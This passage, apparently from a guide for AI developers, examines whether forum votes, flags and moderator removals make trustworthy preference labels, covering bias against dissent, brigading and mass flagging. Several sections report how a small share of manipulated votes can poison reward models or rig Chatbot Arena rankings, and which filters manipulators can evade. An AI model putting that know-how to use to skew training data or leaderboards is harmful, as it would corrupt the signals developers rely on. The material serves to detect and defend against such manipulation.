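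So a model trained on votes agreed with the independent judges better than the votes did. The text of a comment doesn't show whether its author is unpopular or whether it was posted early, so some of these influences may average out over many examples when a model is trained only on the text. This may partly explain why WorldPM's largest model became better at spotting wrong answers. But a model can still learn voters' prejudices against things that show in the wording, such as a political view. The workers were also judging whether a comment was worth reading, not whether it was true.

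In an earlier study, *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a model with about 220 million parameters on Stack Exchange votes alone. They tested it on pairs of answers that language models had written to 500 difficult research questions. The model agreed with human annotators on 38.3% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. In comparisons between GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT, the annotators preferred GPT-4's answer 94% of the time, but the model agreed with them only 28% of the time.

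Random noise in the votes would pull agreement towards 50%, so the model must have learned something that led it to favour the wrong answers here. The researchers blame differences in style between people and language models, noisy votes, and a lack of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. Agreement rose to 66.8% after they added purpose-built training pairs, such as an original answer and a version with planted falsehoods.

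The test measured annotators' preferences rather than factual accuracy, and the model was tiny by current standards. Even so, the result suggests that a model trained on votes for human writing may misjudge text from a language model.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared community votes with decisions by editors, judges and other gatekeepers, using 2.8 million texts from fields including coding, mathematics and fiction. Written criteria explained community votes least well, and tended to explain less as more people took part in a judgement. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, cites earlier findings that upvotes depend partly on how a comment is written. A voter and a specialist may therefore disagree over style or taste without either making a factual mistake.

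A developer can test whether votes follow accuracy in a dataset, using only factual questions. Specialists judge answers from randomly chosen threads without seeing the scores, authors or dates. The developer keeps the pairs in which exactly one answer is accurate and counts how often that answer has the higher score. If the accurate answer scores higher in 70% of 200 pairs from different threads, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The developer also needs to break down the results by topic, because a community that is right about most subjects may be consistently wrong about one.

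Pairs of answers posted within the same hour are also worth examining separately. If the accurate answer wins much more often in these pairs than in others, unequal exposure probably explains many of the errors elsewhere. If it doesn't, voters may prefer the wrong answer even when they see both.

### What downvotes do to their targets

Votes also influence what people write next, and so what later datasets will contain. Cheng and colleagues found that users posted more after being downvoted. They studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. They matched pairs of users who had similar histories and had written comments of similar predicted quality, one received well by readers and the other badly.

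Users whose comments were downvoted then posted about 30% more often. Those whose comments were upvoted posted 20% more often, and those who got no votes posted about 15% less often. Downvoted users were also more likely to stay than upvoted users, but their later comments were slightly worse, judging by the text, and they downvoted other people more. Upvotes did not consistently improve the quality of users' comments.

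Votes on a user's later comments are a problem for training data. After a user's comment was poorly received on CNN, the share of upvotes on their next comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points lower than the text alone predicted. Cheng and colleagues caution that a better text model might find a smaller gap. Still, a doctor whose knuckle correction was poorly received might lose votes on a careful follow-up for reasons unrelated to its content. Using only each author's first comment in a thread would avoid some of these labels, but it would also exclude good follow-ups.

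These results don't directly show what happens to dissenters. Many people get downvotes for being rude or careless, and the study didn't measure whether users changed their opinions. Someone could post more often but stop mentioning an unpopular view, and that dissent would then disappear from the data.

Breitbart, the only political site in the study, is a poor test of how people react to rejection. The researchers counted a comment as badly received if its share of upvotes was in the lowest quarter for that site, among comments with at least ten votes. On Breitbart the cut-off was 96%, so a comment that 95% of voters upvoted could count as badly received.

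The researchers also found that when the votes on a comment split evenly, its supporters and opponents tended to form separate camps that seldom voted on each other's comments. On Breitbart, people who upvoted the same popular comment had often voted on each other's comments before. A hundred upvotes from such a group may reflect far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

### Asking voters to predict the vote

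Prelec and colleagues have a way to detect some mistaken majorities. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They choose the answer that gets more support than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Suppose 100 people say whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Seventy say yes, and on average they expect 90% of people to say the same. The other thirty say no, but they know the myth is common and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is:

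0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%

Only 70% actually say yes. "No" gets 30% of the votes when people predicted 13%, so the method chooses "no".

This works because people who know the right answer often know the popular mistake as well, while those who make the mistake don't realise that many people disagree. In one of the researchers' examples, most people wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said it isn't the capital expected to be outnumbered. Giving more weight to confident people didn't help, because both groups were about equally confident.

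In tests on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. If the majority were wrong on 20 questions out of 100, the method would be wrong on about 16. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split fairly evenly, so the method had fewer chances to overturn the majority.

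The method could also promote a false belief. For example, 95% of people might reject a conspiracy theory and expect 98% to do the same, while the 5% who believe it expect 90% to reject it. The average prediction is that 97.6% will reject it, but only 95% do, so the theory is surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the best answer given the available evidence, but only for idealised respondents who understand how the votes would split if each answer were true. People may also lie in their predictions to help their preferred answer, so the researchers suggest a scoring system that rewards honesty.

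This method needs voters' predictions of how others will vote, which ordinary forum vote logs don't contain. Asking voters in the thread wouldn't solve this if they could already see that one answer was leading by 40 to 12.

A developer could instead put a sample of disputed questions to a new panel that hasn't seen the thread, but a small trial may miss a real benefit. In the researchers' simulations with 50 questions and 30 respondents, the method's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only 40% of trials. The panel would also need some people who know the subject, because the method can only choose between answers that respondents give.

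## Using flags and removals as labels

Moderators remove many posts that are slurs, threats or spam, and a model should learn not to write those. But they also remove some posts for the opinions in them, and a developer can seldom tell which ones from the moderation log. A removal is therefore a less reliable label for bad answers than it seems, even though, unlike a downvote, it means a moderator decided that the post broke a rule.

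### What a flag can mean

On many sites the process starts with a flag. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) describe a Facebook user who posted a still of two men kissing in the British soap opera EastEnders. Several people flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook removed it. After a public controversy, the company restored the picture and apologised.

Some of the people who reported the picture may have believed it broke the rule on sexual content. Others may have found it offensive without thinking about the rules, or wanted it removed because they disagreed with showing gay couples. The log entry would be the same in each case.

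Crawford and Gillespie describe the simplest kind of flag as a technical version of "I object". The video service Vine had one report button and no way to give a reason. The New York Times offered readers a short menu of reasons, such as vulgar, off topic and inflammatory, while the Guardian made its readers type an explanation. YouTube asked for a category, a subcategory and the point in the video where the problem appeared.

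These menus date from 2014, but a longer menu would have the same problem because the site would still choose the categories. A reader who disagrees with a post has no "I disagree" option and has to pick something else or give up. Crawford and Gillespie also note that readers have no flag for a post that is troubling but worth keeping. The recorded reason is therefore only weak evidence that a post broke that rule.

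Flags also depend on who is reading. In a survey experiment with false headlines, reported in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Democrats had a 0.49 probability of reporting a headline as harmful, compared with 0.27 for Republicans. The probability of wanting it removed was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. A forum with mostly Republican readers might therefore produce far fewer flags than one with mostly Democratic readers for the same false post.

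People agree more about hate speech than about misinformation. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, most participants chose to remove hateful posts, with removal rates between 55% and 60% whichever group the posts attacked. Republicans and Democrats both prioritized posts attacking Black or Jewish people over posts attacking white people. A developer can probably trust flags for hate speech more than flags for misinformation.

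### From flag to training label

Suppose a reader flags the knuckle correction as medical misinformation, and a moderator agrees and removes it. A developer later uses the removed correction as the rejected answer in a training pair, with the surviving warning as the preferred one. The label reflects the judgement of one reader and one moderator, though it looks like the community's. Each step also discarded information that might have exposed the mistake.

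The site decides how urgent a flag is before a moderator sees it. Crawford and Gillespie report that YouTube reviewed some categories immediately and ranked the rest. YouTube also let selected "super flaggers", including a London police unit, report up to 20 videos at a time. A removal log may therefore reflect the priorities of a few trusted accounts.

Reviewers can usually only approve, deny or escalate, so they cannot record doubt. Their workload can also be heavy. A Reddit moderator told ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, that a single user can report every comment on a six-month-old post for spurious reasons. Moderators then have to check the reports one by one. Rejected reports would be useful to a developer as evidence that a reader objected to a post that broke no rule, but a log of removals omits them.

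After a removal, outsiders such as the developer can see that the post is gone, and perhaps a rule number, but not the discussion that led to the decision. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out in *(In)visible moderation* that this limited visibility makes bias in moderation hard to assess.

The last step also needs examples of acceptable posts, and developers usually take these from the posts that stayed up. Some of those broke the rules without anyone noticing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates how common such posts are on Reddit. The study trained classifiers on removed and surviving comments, tuned them to catch 99% of violations, and had crowd workers check a sample of the comments the classifiers picked out. A developer could use the same procedure to clean the "acceptable" half of a dataset.

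### What moderators remove

For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues collected 4.6 million removed Reddit comments. Reddit didn't display the text of comments after removal, so from May 2016 to March 2017 they saved public comments as people posted them, then checked a day later which ones moderators had taken down.

More than a million of these were replies to other removed comments. When moderators remove a comment, they often delete all the replies below it, so an accurate correction can disappear because it answered a false claim. The researchers discarded these replies, and a developer should do the same. Otherwise the dataset will label some accurate corrections as bad answers.

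After further filtering, they had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to distinguish its removed comments from an equal number of surviving ones. The average F1 score, which combines the share of predicted removals that were real with the share of real removals the classifier caught, was 71.4%. By the usual formula, a classifier that marked every comment as removed would score 67% on such evenly split data, so a comment's wording gave only a modest indication of whether moderators would remove it.

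The researchers then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers and looked at the comments that at least 96 of them would remove. Three annotators grouped these comments under eight shared norms. Most of the norms are common in written rules, such as bans on racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks and links to pornography.

The list also includes abuse or criticism of moderators and opposing political views about Donald Trump. Which views are unwelcome depends on the subreddit. The published example of each type contains insults or obscenities, so moderators may have objected to the tone. But the researchers say the comments about moderators mostly came from members unhappy with moderation decisions. A model trained on these removals could learn to avoid complaints about moderation as well as swearing.

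Some norms applied only to certain groups of subreddits. The largest group had 43 subreddits, including politics, news and technology. There, the classifiers singled out comments that disagreed with other users and comments that cited Wikipedia or other links to support an argument. In one example of disagreement, the commenter politely grants the other person's point before suggesting a different approach. This is worrying if the goal is to preserve accurate minority answers, because a good correction often disagrees with someone and cites a source.

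This finding needs some caution because the norms come from what classifiers predicted. The researchers didn't know why moderators had removed any particular comment, and they lacked the surrounding conversations. Annotators could not identify a norm in 32 of the 100 topics examined. Some norms matched the written rules of Reddit or a subreddit, but more did not.

The data also mixed decisions by people with those by AutoModerator, a program that many subreddits use to remove comments containing listed words. Newer data may make it possible to separate the two. *Who, Why, and How* examines 11.8 million Reddit moderation events from 2021 to 2025, taking into account who or what moderated the post and the kind of violation.

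Knowing the reason for a removal makes it much more useful as a label. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2019) released more than 2 million removed comments and automatically labelled about 40,000 of them with the norm they broke. A developer could use the slurs and personal attacks as negative examples and leave out the criticism of moderators. Because a program assigned these labels, checking a sample by hand would be sensible.

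### Whose posts moderators remove

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) provide the clearest evidence of political bias in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*. They estimated the political views of users and moderators in more than a hundred subreddits and found that moderators were more likely to remove comments from users whose politics opposed their own. The data covered more than 600 million comments, according to Çıtak (2024) in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*.

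In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024), Huang said that Reddit leans left on average but that the bias was not limited to one side. The political gap between a commenter and the forum's moderators is what matters for a dataset. A developer who combines several subreddits may therefore collect opposite biases, which won't necessarily cancel out within any one topic.

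Experiments described in Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* suggest that people delete comments more for their content than for how offensive they are. Participants whose identity was closely tied to a political cause deleted about 13% to 18% more opposing comments than agreeing ones, compared with 0% to 9% more among less committed participants. Tone therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why comments against a forum's prevailing politics are removed, although the people who write them might also be ruder, which would raise their removal rate for a legitimate reason.

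Removals can also affect what people write later. Huang and colleagues matched similar users and found that those who had comments removed by moderators later posted less political speech in the same subreddit. The study of news sites, in which users posted more after receiving downvotes, did not test whether their political speech changed.

Even moderation that ignores ideology might suppress dissent. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that removing only toxic posts can discourage people, particularly those in an ideological minority, from writing non-toxic ones. If this happens in practice, a developer could audit every removal, find no mistakes, and still have a dataset with too little dissent.

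In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down any of their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Overall, 29% said yes. Transgender people said yes more often than cisgender people (46% vs. 26%), as did conservatives compared with moderates (34% vs. 25%). Black participants did not differ significantly from white participants on this question, but they were more likely to have lost an account (16% vs. 10%).

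A second survey asked what the sites had removed, and the researchers analysed answers from 207 people in these three groups. Among conservatives, 20% described content that the researchers judged to be clearly false, and 10% described hate speech. Most removals of conservatives' content seemed to follow the sites' written rules. Among transgender participants, 21% had content removed as "adult" although it appeared to follow the rules. One had used Facebook to share a link to an educational blog about surgery, a context in which Facebook explicitly allows nudity. Among Black participants, 11% had posts about racism or racial justice removed.

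The three groups therefore had similar complaints but apparently different grounds for them. A developer who discarded every disputed removal would restore a lot of misinformation along with posts that sites had removed by mistake.

This evidence is limited because the researchers could not see the removed posts and relied on participants' descriptions. They asked only about removals that people disagreed with. They also note that all four of them are politically liberal, which could have influenced what they judged harmful. Participants attributed about two-thirds of the removals to the platform itself and fewer than a quarter to volunteer moderators, so the results may not apply to a subreddit's log.

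### How dissent becomes a warning sign

A small bias in moderation can have a large effect on a classifier. Suppose a forum has 900 posts that take the majority view and 100 that dissent. In both groups, 5% of posts break the rules, and moderators remove 80% of those. They also wrongly remove 1% of the majority posts that follow the rules and 10% of the dissenting posts that do.

| | Majority posts | Dissenting posts |
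|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 100 |
| Break the rules | 45 | 5 |
| Break the rules and removed | 36 | 4 |
| Follow the rules but removed | 8.55 | 9.5 |
| Removal rate | 4.95% | 13.5% |

The fractions are averages over many such forums. Both groups behave equally well, but moderators remove dissenting posts 2.7 times as often. A classifier trained on this log learns to treat dissent itself as a warning sign.

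A more capable classifier would not necessarily fix this. Even if it could detect every broken rule, its training data would still show moderators removing 10% of the dissenting posts that follow the rules and only 1% of the majority posts that do. Using the opinion expressed in a post would improve its predictions of removals, so training would favour doing so.

Balancing the dataset makes the consequences more serious. Suppose the developer trains on equal numbers of removed and surviving posts, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues did. Dissenting posts make up 23% of the removed half and 9% of the surviving half. A classifier whose only input was the side a post took would assign a 72% probability of removal to a dissenting post and 46% to a majority post. With a cut-off of 50%, it would reject every dissenting post, although moderators had kept 86.5% of them.

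The log alone can't show that moderators are biased. The same removal rates would occur if moderators wrongly removed 1% of rule-abiding posts in both groups but about 16% of dissenting posts broke the rules. Someone has to read the posts to tell these cases apart.

*Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, a study of YouTube comments, uses two tests that make this distinction. The first, independence, is met if removal rates are the same for both political sides. The second, separation, is met if the two sides have the same removal rates for comments that are alike in some relevant respect, such as whether they contain hate speech. The forum fails the first test in both versions of the example, but it fails the second only when moderators are biased.

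According to Haimson and colleagues, the YouTube researchers found that comments on left-leaning and right-leaning videos were moderated equally. The same team had earlier found heavier moderation on right-leaning videos and linked it to more misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship there. This is good evidence that removals can follow the rules even when the raw rates differ. But the evidence concerns the politics of the video, and a comment may oppose the video it appears under.

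Fixing the labels in the forum example takes fairly little work, because reviewers would need to read only the 58 or so removed posts out of 1,000. If they correctly identified the 18 that broke no rule and the developer moved these to the surviving group, the removal rate would be 4% on both sides. Moderators would still have missed ten posts that broke the rules, but these make up 1% of each side's posts, so they create no bias against dissent. The reviewers should work from the written rules, and preferably not all share the moderators' politics.

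### Learning from what a community lets stand

Some communities have no usable log of removals, and asking people to label posts on a sensitive subject may be unethical. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose learning from the posts that remain. They assume that replies a community accepts tend to resemble one another, so a new reply that resembles many of them is probably acceptable too.

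The method, DGRO for short, first converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For a new question, it finds the 150 most similar earlier contexts and collects the replies to them. It then scores a candidate reply x by its average closeness to those replies:

score(x) = log[(1/n) × sum of K(x, xj)]

K(x, xj) = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

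Here n is the number of earlier replies, xj is one of them, and d is the distance between its embedding and that of x. K is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as d grows. The width σ, set from the typical distance between replies, controls how quickly K falls. The candidate with the higher score becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair, and DPO training proceeds as usual.

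Gerard and Volkova tested the score on pairs from seven subreddits in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The table shows how often it picked the reply that voters preferred. "Whole subreddit" compares each candidate with a random set of 1,000 replies on any subject. SteamSHP is the Stanford reward model trained on vote labels.

| Subreddit | DGRO score (similar contexts) | Whole subreddit | SteamSHP |
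|---|---|---|---|
| askhistorians | 72% | 60% | 74% |
| askhr | 71% | 68% | 75% |
| asksciencefiction | 65% | 49% | 72% |
| asksocialscience | 64% | 59% | 80% |
| changemyview | 61% | 57% | 68% |
| askbaking | 60% | 53% | 65% |
| askculinary | 57% | 51% | 72% |

The score used no vote labels and still came close to SteamSHP in askhistorians and askhr, though it was well behind in askculinary and asksocialscience. But the test is weak evidence about acceptance, because the pool of earlier replies contained both the winners and the losers of the training pairs. The score therefore measured resemblance to typical replies, whether or not they were popular. The Stanford dataset also excludes comments that voters had pushed below zero, which are the clearest cases of rejection.

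Accuracy was higher where the winning reply had a larger lead in votes. The correlation was 0.48 across all seven subreddits. Within individual subreddits it ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 and was statistically significant in four of them. Gerard and Volkova take this as evidence that the score captures real community preferences. The result also suggests that the method will reproduce a misconception most reliably when the community strongly favours it.

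The formula penalises rare positions even when nobody objects to them. Suppose the similar contexts contain 150 replies about cracking knuckles, of which 135 give the warning and 15 give the correction. For simplicity, assume that replies on the same side have identical embeddings and that the two sides are far apart. Before taking logs, a new warning scores 135/150, or 0.9, and a new correction scores 0.1, so the warning becomes the chosen answer. The result would be the same if readers had thanked everyone who posted a correction, because the score depends only on the number of similar replies.

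With real embeddings, a minority that words its answer consistently could outscore a majority whose replies vary a lot. The warning and the correction also share most of their words, so their embeddings might be close together, and the score would then barely distinguish them. Developers should test DGRO on pairs of opposing answers before using it on disputed questions.

Gerard and Volkova later trained a small language model for eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and for Russian-language groups documenting a conflict. Three commercial language models judged the results for relevance and how authentic they sounded. Their judgments matched those of the majority of a human expert panel about 78% of the time.

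DGRO's answers beat the original model's in 72% to 81% of comparisons. Against a model trained only to imitate the community's posts, they won 54% to 58% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the Reddit eating disorder groups, 58.8% in the text and 53.8% in the table. The table's figure is safer to use because it has a margin of error, 3.1 points, which puts the result only just above an even split. None of these comparisons measured whether the advice was accurate or safe, and a reply can sound authentic in an eating disorder group and still be harmful.

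The method can also produce arbitrary labels when neither candidate resembles the earlier replies. In one example, someone wrote that pharmacies were selling their own versions of the weight-loss drug semaglutide during a shortage. A member, apparently a doctor, had replied that nobody could guarantee these versions were safe. Of the two machine-written candidates, DGRO selected an irrelevant sentence explaining the keto diet.

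Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance is not the same as endorsement or consent, and that the data exclude silent readers and people who have left. By design, the method reproduces whatever a community accepts, including misinformation and harmful norms, and organised groups could manipulate it by promoting their own posts. They advise against using it across a whole platform, and say that small, polarised or fast-changing communities still need people to supply the labels.

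## Finding organised voting and flagging in the data

With the right logs, a developer can look for brigading, as when forty people privately agreed to downvote the knuckle correction. But people who reached the same opinion separately can leave most of the same signs as organised voters.

### Organised votes and honest agreement

A brigade may consist of real people with one account each, whereas fake accounts let one person vote many times. Bought votes come from a seller, who may run fake accounts or pay real people. In mass flagging, a brigade uses the report button to get a post or account taken down.

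*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) defines "brigading" as mass commenting or posting to harass or silence people, and calls organised false flagging "mass reporting". Meta's cases of brigading are therefore not evidence about votes.

Many people can also dislike an answer independently. Suppose a rheumatologist mentions the knuckle thread in a newsletter, and forty colleagues read it and downvote the warning. They arrive within the same hour through the same link, several open accounts to vote, and all of them vote the same way. The log would look much the same if a group chat had sent forty people to bury the correction. If the newsletter asked its readers to vote, their votes would even meet the definition of brigading, although the voters knew the subject, so evidence of coordination doesn't show which answer is right.

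A model learns from a brigade's label if the developer misses the brigade, but a filter that is too strict deletes real dissent. That dissent can make up a larger share of the deletions than the filter's error rate suggests. Suppose 10,000 threads each contain a sudden burst of votes, and 500 of those bursts are organised. A filter that catches 80% of the organised bursts and 10% of the honest ones will remove 400 organised bursts and 950 honest ones, so about 70% of the bursts it removes are honest.

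### What platforms and experiments have found

Reddit revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to a June 2026 post by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, reported in PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many such votes Reddit misses, or what share of all votes they make up. PPC Land describes them as votes from inauthentic accounts, so the total may leave out votes from brigades of real users. Reddit removes the revoked votes from the public tally, but a developer who copied the scores earlier will still have them, so it would be sensible to collect the scores again some weeks later.

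Language models have become a reason to manipulate forums. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) describes marketers who plant posts on Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat them as genuine opinion. One agency's founder said ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day. Reddit reported catching 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. These figures don't cover votes, but anyone who plants a post has an obvious reason to upvote it.

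The best-documented cases of mass flagging come from Meta. In 2021 the company removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Gleicher writes that its members submitted hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. The members relied mainly on real and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake identities alone could have missed many of them. Meta also removed a network in Italy and France that was linked to an anti-vaccination movement and had swamped doctors, journalists and politicians with hostile comments.

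A network in Bolivia combined fake accounts with mass flagging of opposition figures. The network had links to the government and the ruling party, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023). Meta has taken down more than 200 networks since 2017, according to its *Security* page, but that total also includes covert influence operations and cyber espionage. The total can't show how common mass flagging is, because it covers only the networks that Meta found.

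Experiments better show what a few votes can do. Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating visibility of political and apolitical threads on Reddit via score boosting*, studied the use of added votes to make threads more visible. An earlier Reddit experiment, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), found that a single random upvote made a post 7.9% more likely to finish with a score of at least 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. A random downvote made no difference at these scores.

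Researchers funded by Radio Free Asia used fake accounts to manipulate Reddit votes, for which they later apologised. Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts* reports that they easily got posts onto the front page of the security subreddit r/netsec. They had less success in r/worldnews, where more users were active, but could still push posts down, for example from 70 points to 30. Small specialist communities may therefore be easier to manipulate, which matters because developers often choose them for their expertise.

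Friends can have a similar effect without fake accounts. Glenski and Weninger describe how, on the news site Digg, a poster's friends would vote early to make the post visible to everyone else. Only users with many friends could expect to reach the front page.

### How little bad data it takes

A small share of manipulated pairs may bias a reward model even when the rest of the data is sound. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that many preference models favour answers with lists, links, bold text or emojis, and that less than 1% of biased data was enough to build a significant bias of this kind into a reward model. Later training can then exploit the bias, because changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content.

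A bias in format can affect answers on every subject, but a brigade usually cares about only one. A brigade can therefore matter even if it changes a much smaller share of the dataset. Suppose a dataset has a million pairs, of which 200 concern joint pain. A group that reverses 150 of these changes only 0.015% of the dataset, but three-quarters of the labels on joint pain.

More detailed evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated manipulation on about 1.7 million past votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, or about 0.2% of the total. Moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took only 381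 votes, because low-ranked models had fewer votes to outweigh. The site's operators said they knew of no real attempts at such manipulation.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate simulation that added 20,000 votes to a similar set of records. Under ideal conditions for the manipulator, the most effective strategies raised a model by about ten places on average. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the average gains were three and five places. Votes on other models could also move the target model's rank, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates all the scores together. A developer who inspects only the votes on one suspicious item may therefore miss part of the manipulation.

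A ranking can be just as fragile when nobody is cheating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the result. Removing 0.003% of the votes (about three in every 100,000) was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust.

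These are worst cases, since the method looks for the most influential votes, and losing the same number at random would rarely matter. Leaderboards are also more fragile than reward models in one respect, because a tiny change in score reverses the order of two nearly tied models. The method is still useful to a developer who ranks items with a Bradley-Terry model, because it lists the most influential votes so that someone can read them. Huang and colleagues ran it on about 50,000 votes in less than three minutes on a personal computer. It can miss some fragile rankings, so a clean result doesn't guarantee that a ranking is robust.

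### Defences and whom they exclude

The Chatbot Arena studies also tested defences. Min and colleagues tried suspending users who cast the same kind of vote many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, but a manipulator who varied their votes could avoid suspension.

They also tried discarding any vote that went strongly against past results. If past votes implied that model A would beat model B more than 70% of the time, the filter threw out every new vote for B. The most effective strategies still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest version of the filter.

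This filter would be a poor choice for a forum. If 75% of honest voters prefer the knuckle warning and 25% prefer the correction, the filter would discard every vote for the correction. Recorded support for the warning would rise from 75% to 100%, even if nobody had tried to manipulate the thread.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test of each user's voting history. The test assumes that honest users have similar preferences, and calculates how likely a user's votes would be if they came from a typical honest voter. A user counts as suspicious if that probability is below 1%. The test caught manipulators who voted randomly when their favoured model wasn't involved, but not those who followed the public ranking.

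The assumption is reasonable for detecting someone who always votes for one company's chatbot. It is much less reasonable where voters sincerely disagree. Suppose the usual split on health questions is 70 to 30, and a doctor sides with the 30% in four threads out of four. For a typical voter, the probability of this is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

This is below 1%, so the test would mark the doctor as malicious after four votes. A developer who uses the test should at least check who fails it, and should never discard users only because they disagree with the majority.

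Some defences don't depend on what people vote for. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* recommends logins, limits on each account's activity, and puzzles that are hard for programs to solve. The researchers estimate that manipulating an unprotected leaderboard costs about $440, and these measures raise that cost. They don't stop someone who can hire many real people, and requiring a login may change who takes part. But they are less likely than the other filters to single out dissenters. Only the site can apply them, so a developer who collects old votes needs to find out which measures were in place when the votes were cast.

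### Checks and the logs they need

Dataset builders usually start work after the voting is over. The table lists five checks, what each requires, and how honest users could produce the same pattern.

| Check | Log needed | Possible with final public totals only? | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst in time | Time of each vote, or scores saved at regular intervals | No | A popular site linked to the thread |
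| Accounts that vote together | Account and direction of each vote | No | Shared interests or friendship |
| New accounts | Creation date and activity of each voter | No | Newcomers joined to correct a mistake |
| Arrivals from one outside link | Page each voter came from | No | Experts read the same newsletter |
| Score before and after a burst | Time and direction of each vote, or scores saved at regular intervals | No | New evidence changed people's minds |

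Comparing the answers within a thread helps to explain a burst of votes. When a thread becomes popular, most of its answers gain votes. If one answer receives forty downvotes in an hour while the others receive almost no votes, popularity alone is a poor explanation.

To find accounts that vote together, a developer can compare the number of posts on which two accounts both voted with the number expected by chance:

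expected shared posts = (a × b) / N

Here a and b are the numbers of posts each account voted on, and N is the number of posts both could have voted on. If each voted on 50 posts out of 10,000, they would share 0.25 posts on average by chance, so 30 would be remarkable. But if both users read only one forum with 200 posts, the expected number is 12.5. N should therefore count only posts in communities that both users read. Even a large overlap may reflect friendship, as with the Breitbart readers who regularly upvoted one another, so it helps to check whether the accounts also vote within minutes of each other.

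Account age is easy to check, but organisers can get around the check by creating accounts well in advance. Meta (2026) reports finding about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes someone was storing so that they would be old when needed. An old account that has hardly ever voted therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a new one. Neither is proof of organised voting, since many real people read for years before they first vote.

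A site may hold much of this information without publishing it. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes an entry from Reddit's anti-spam system that the site accidentally showed to moderators in 2021. The entry recorded the age and karma (running score) of a comment author's account, the number of reports on the comment, the network provider, the email domain and the page the author had come from. It concerned a comment rather than a vote, but it suggests that Reddit could run checks that outsiders can't.

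A developer with only the final totals can't run any of the five checks. Someone who saved the public scores every few minutes can look for bursts and compare scores before and after, but can't tell who voted or where they came from. Outsiders can't check which Reddit accounts vote together, because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes. X publishes individual ratings of Community Notes, where coordinated raters are also a problem.

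If no log is available, capping the number of pairs taken from each thread limits the damage from an undetected brigade. Requiring a large vote lead helps less, because a brigade can produce one.

To detect mass flagging, a developer needs a separate log that records the time of every flag, the account that sent it and the moderator's decision, including decisions to leave the post up. A developer who has only a list of removals can't tell whether one reader reported a post or a network reported it a thousand times. If the log shows that a post was removed after a burst of flags, the developer should not use it as a rejected answer until someone has read it and checked it against the rules.

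### One thread with and without the burst

In a hypothetical version of the knuckle thread, most voters prefer the correction. At nine in the evening, it receives forty downvotes within forty minutes.

| Period | Correction: up / down | Warning: up / down |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21:00 | 26 / 4 | 21 / 6 |
| 21:00 to 21:40 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 0 |
| After 21:40 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| Total | 29 / 45 | 25 / 7 |

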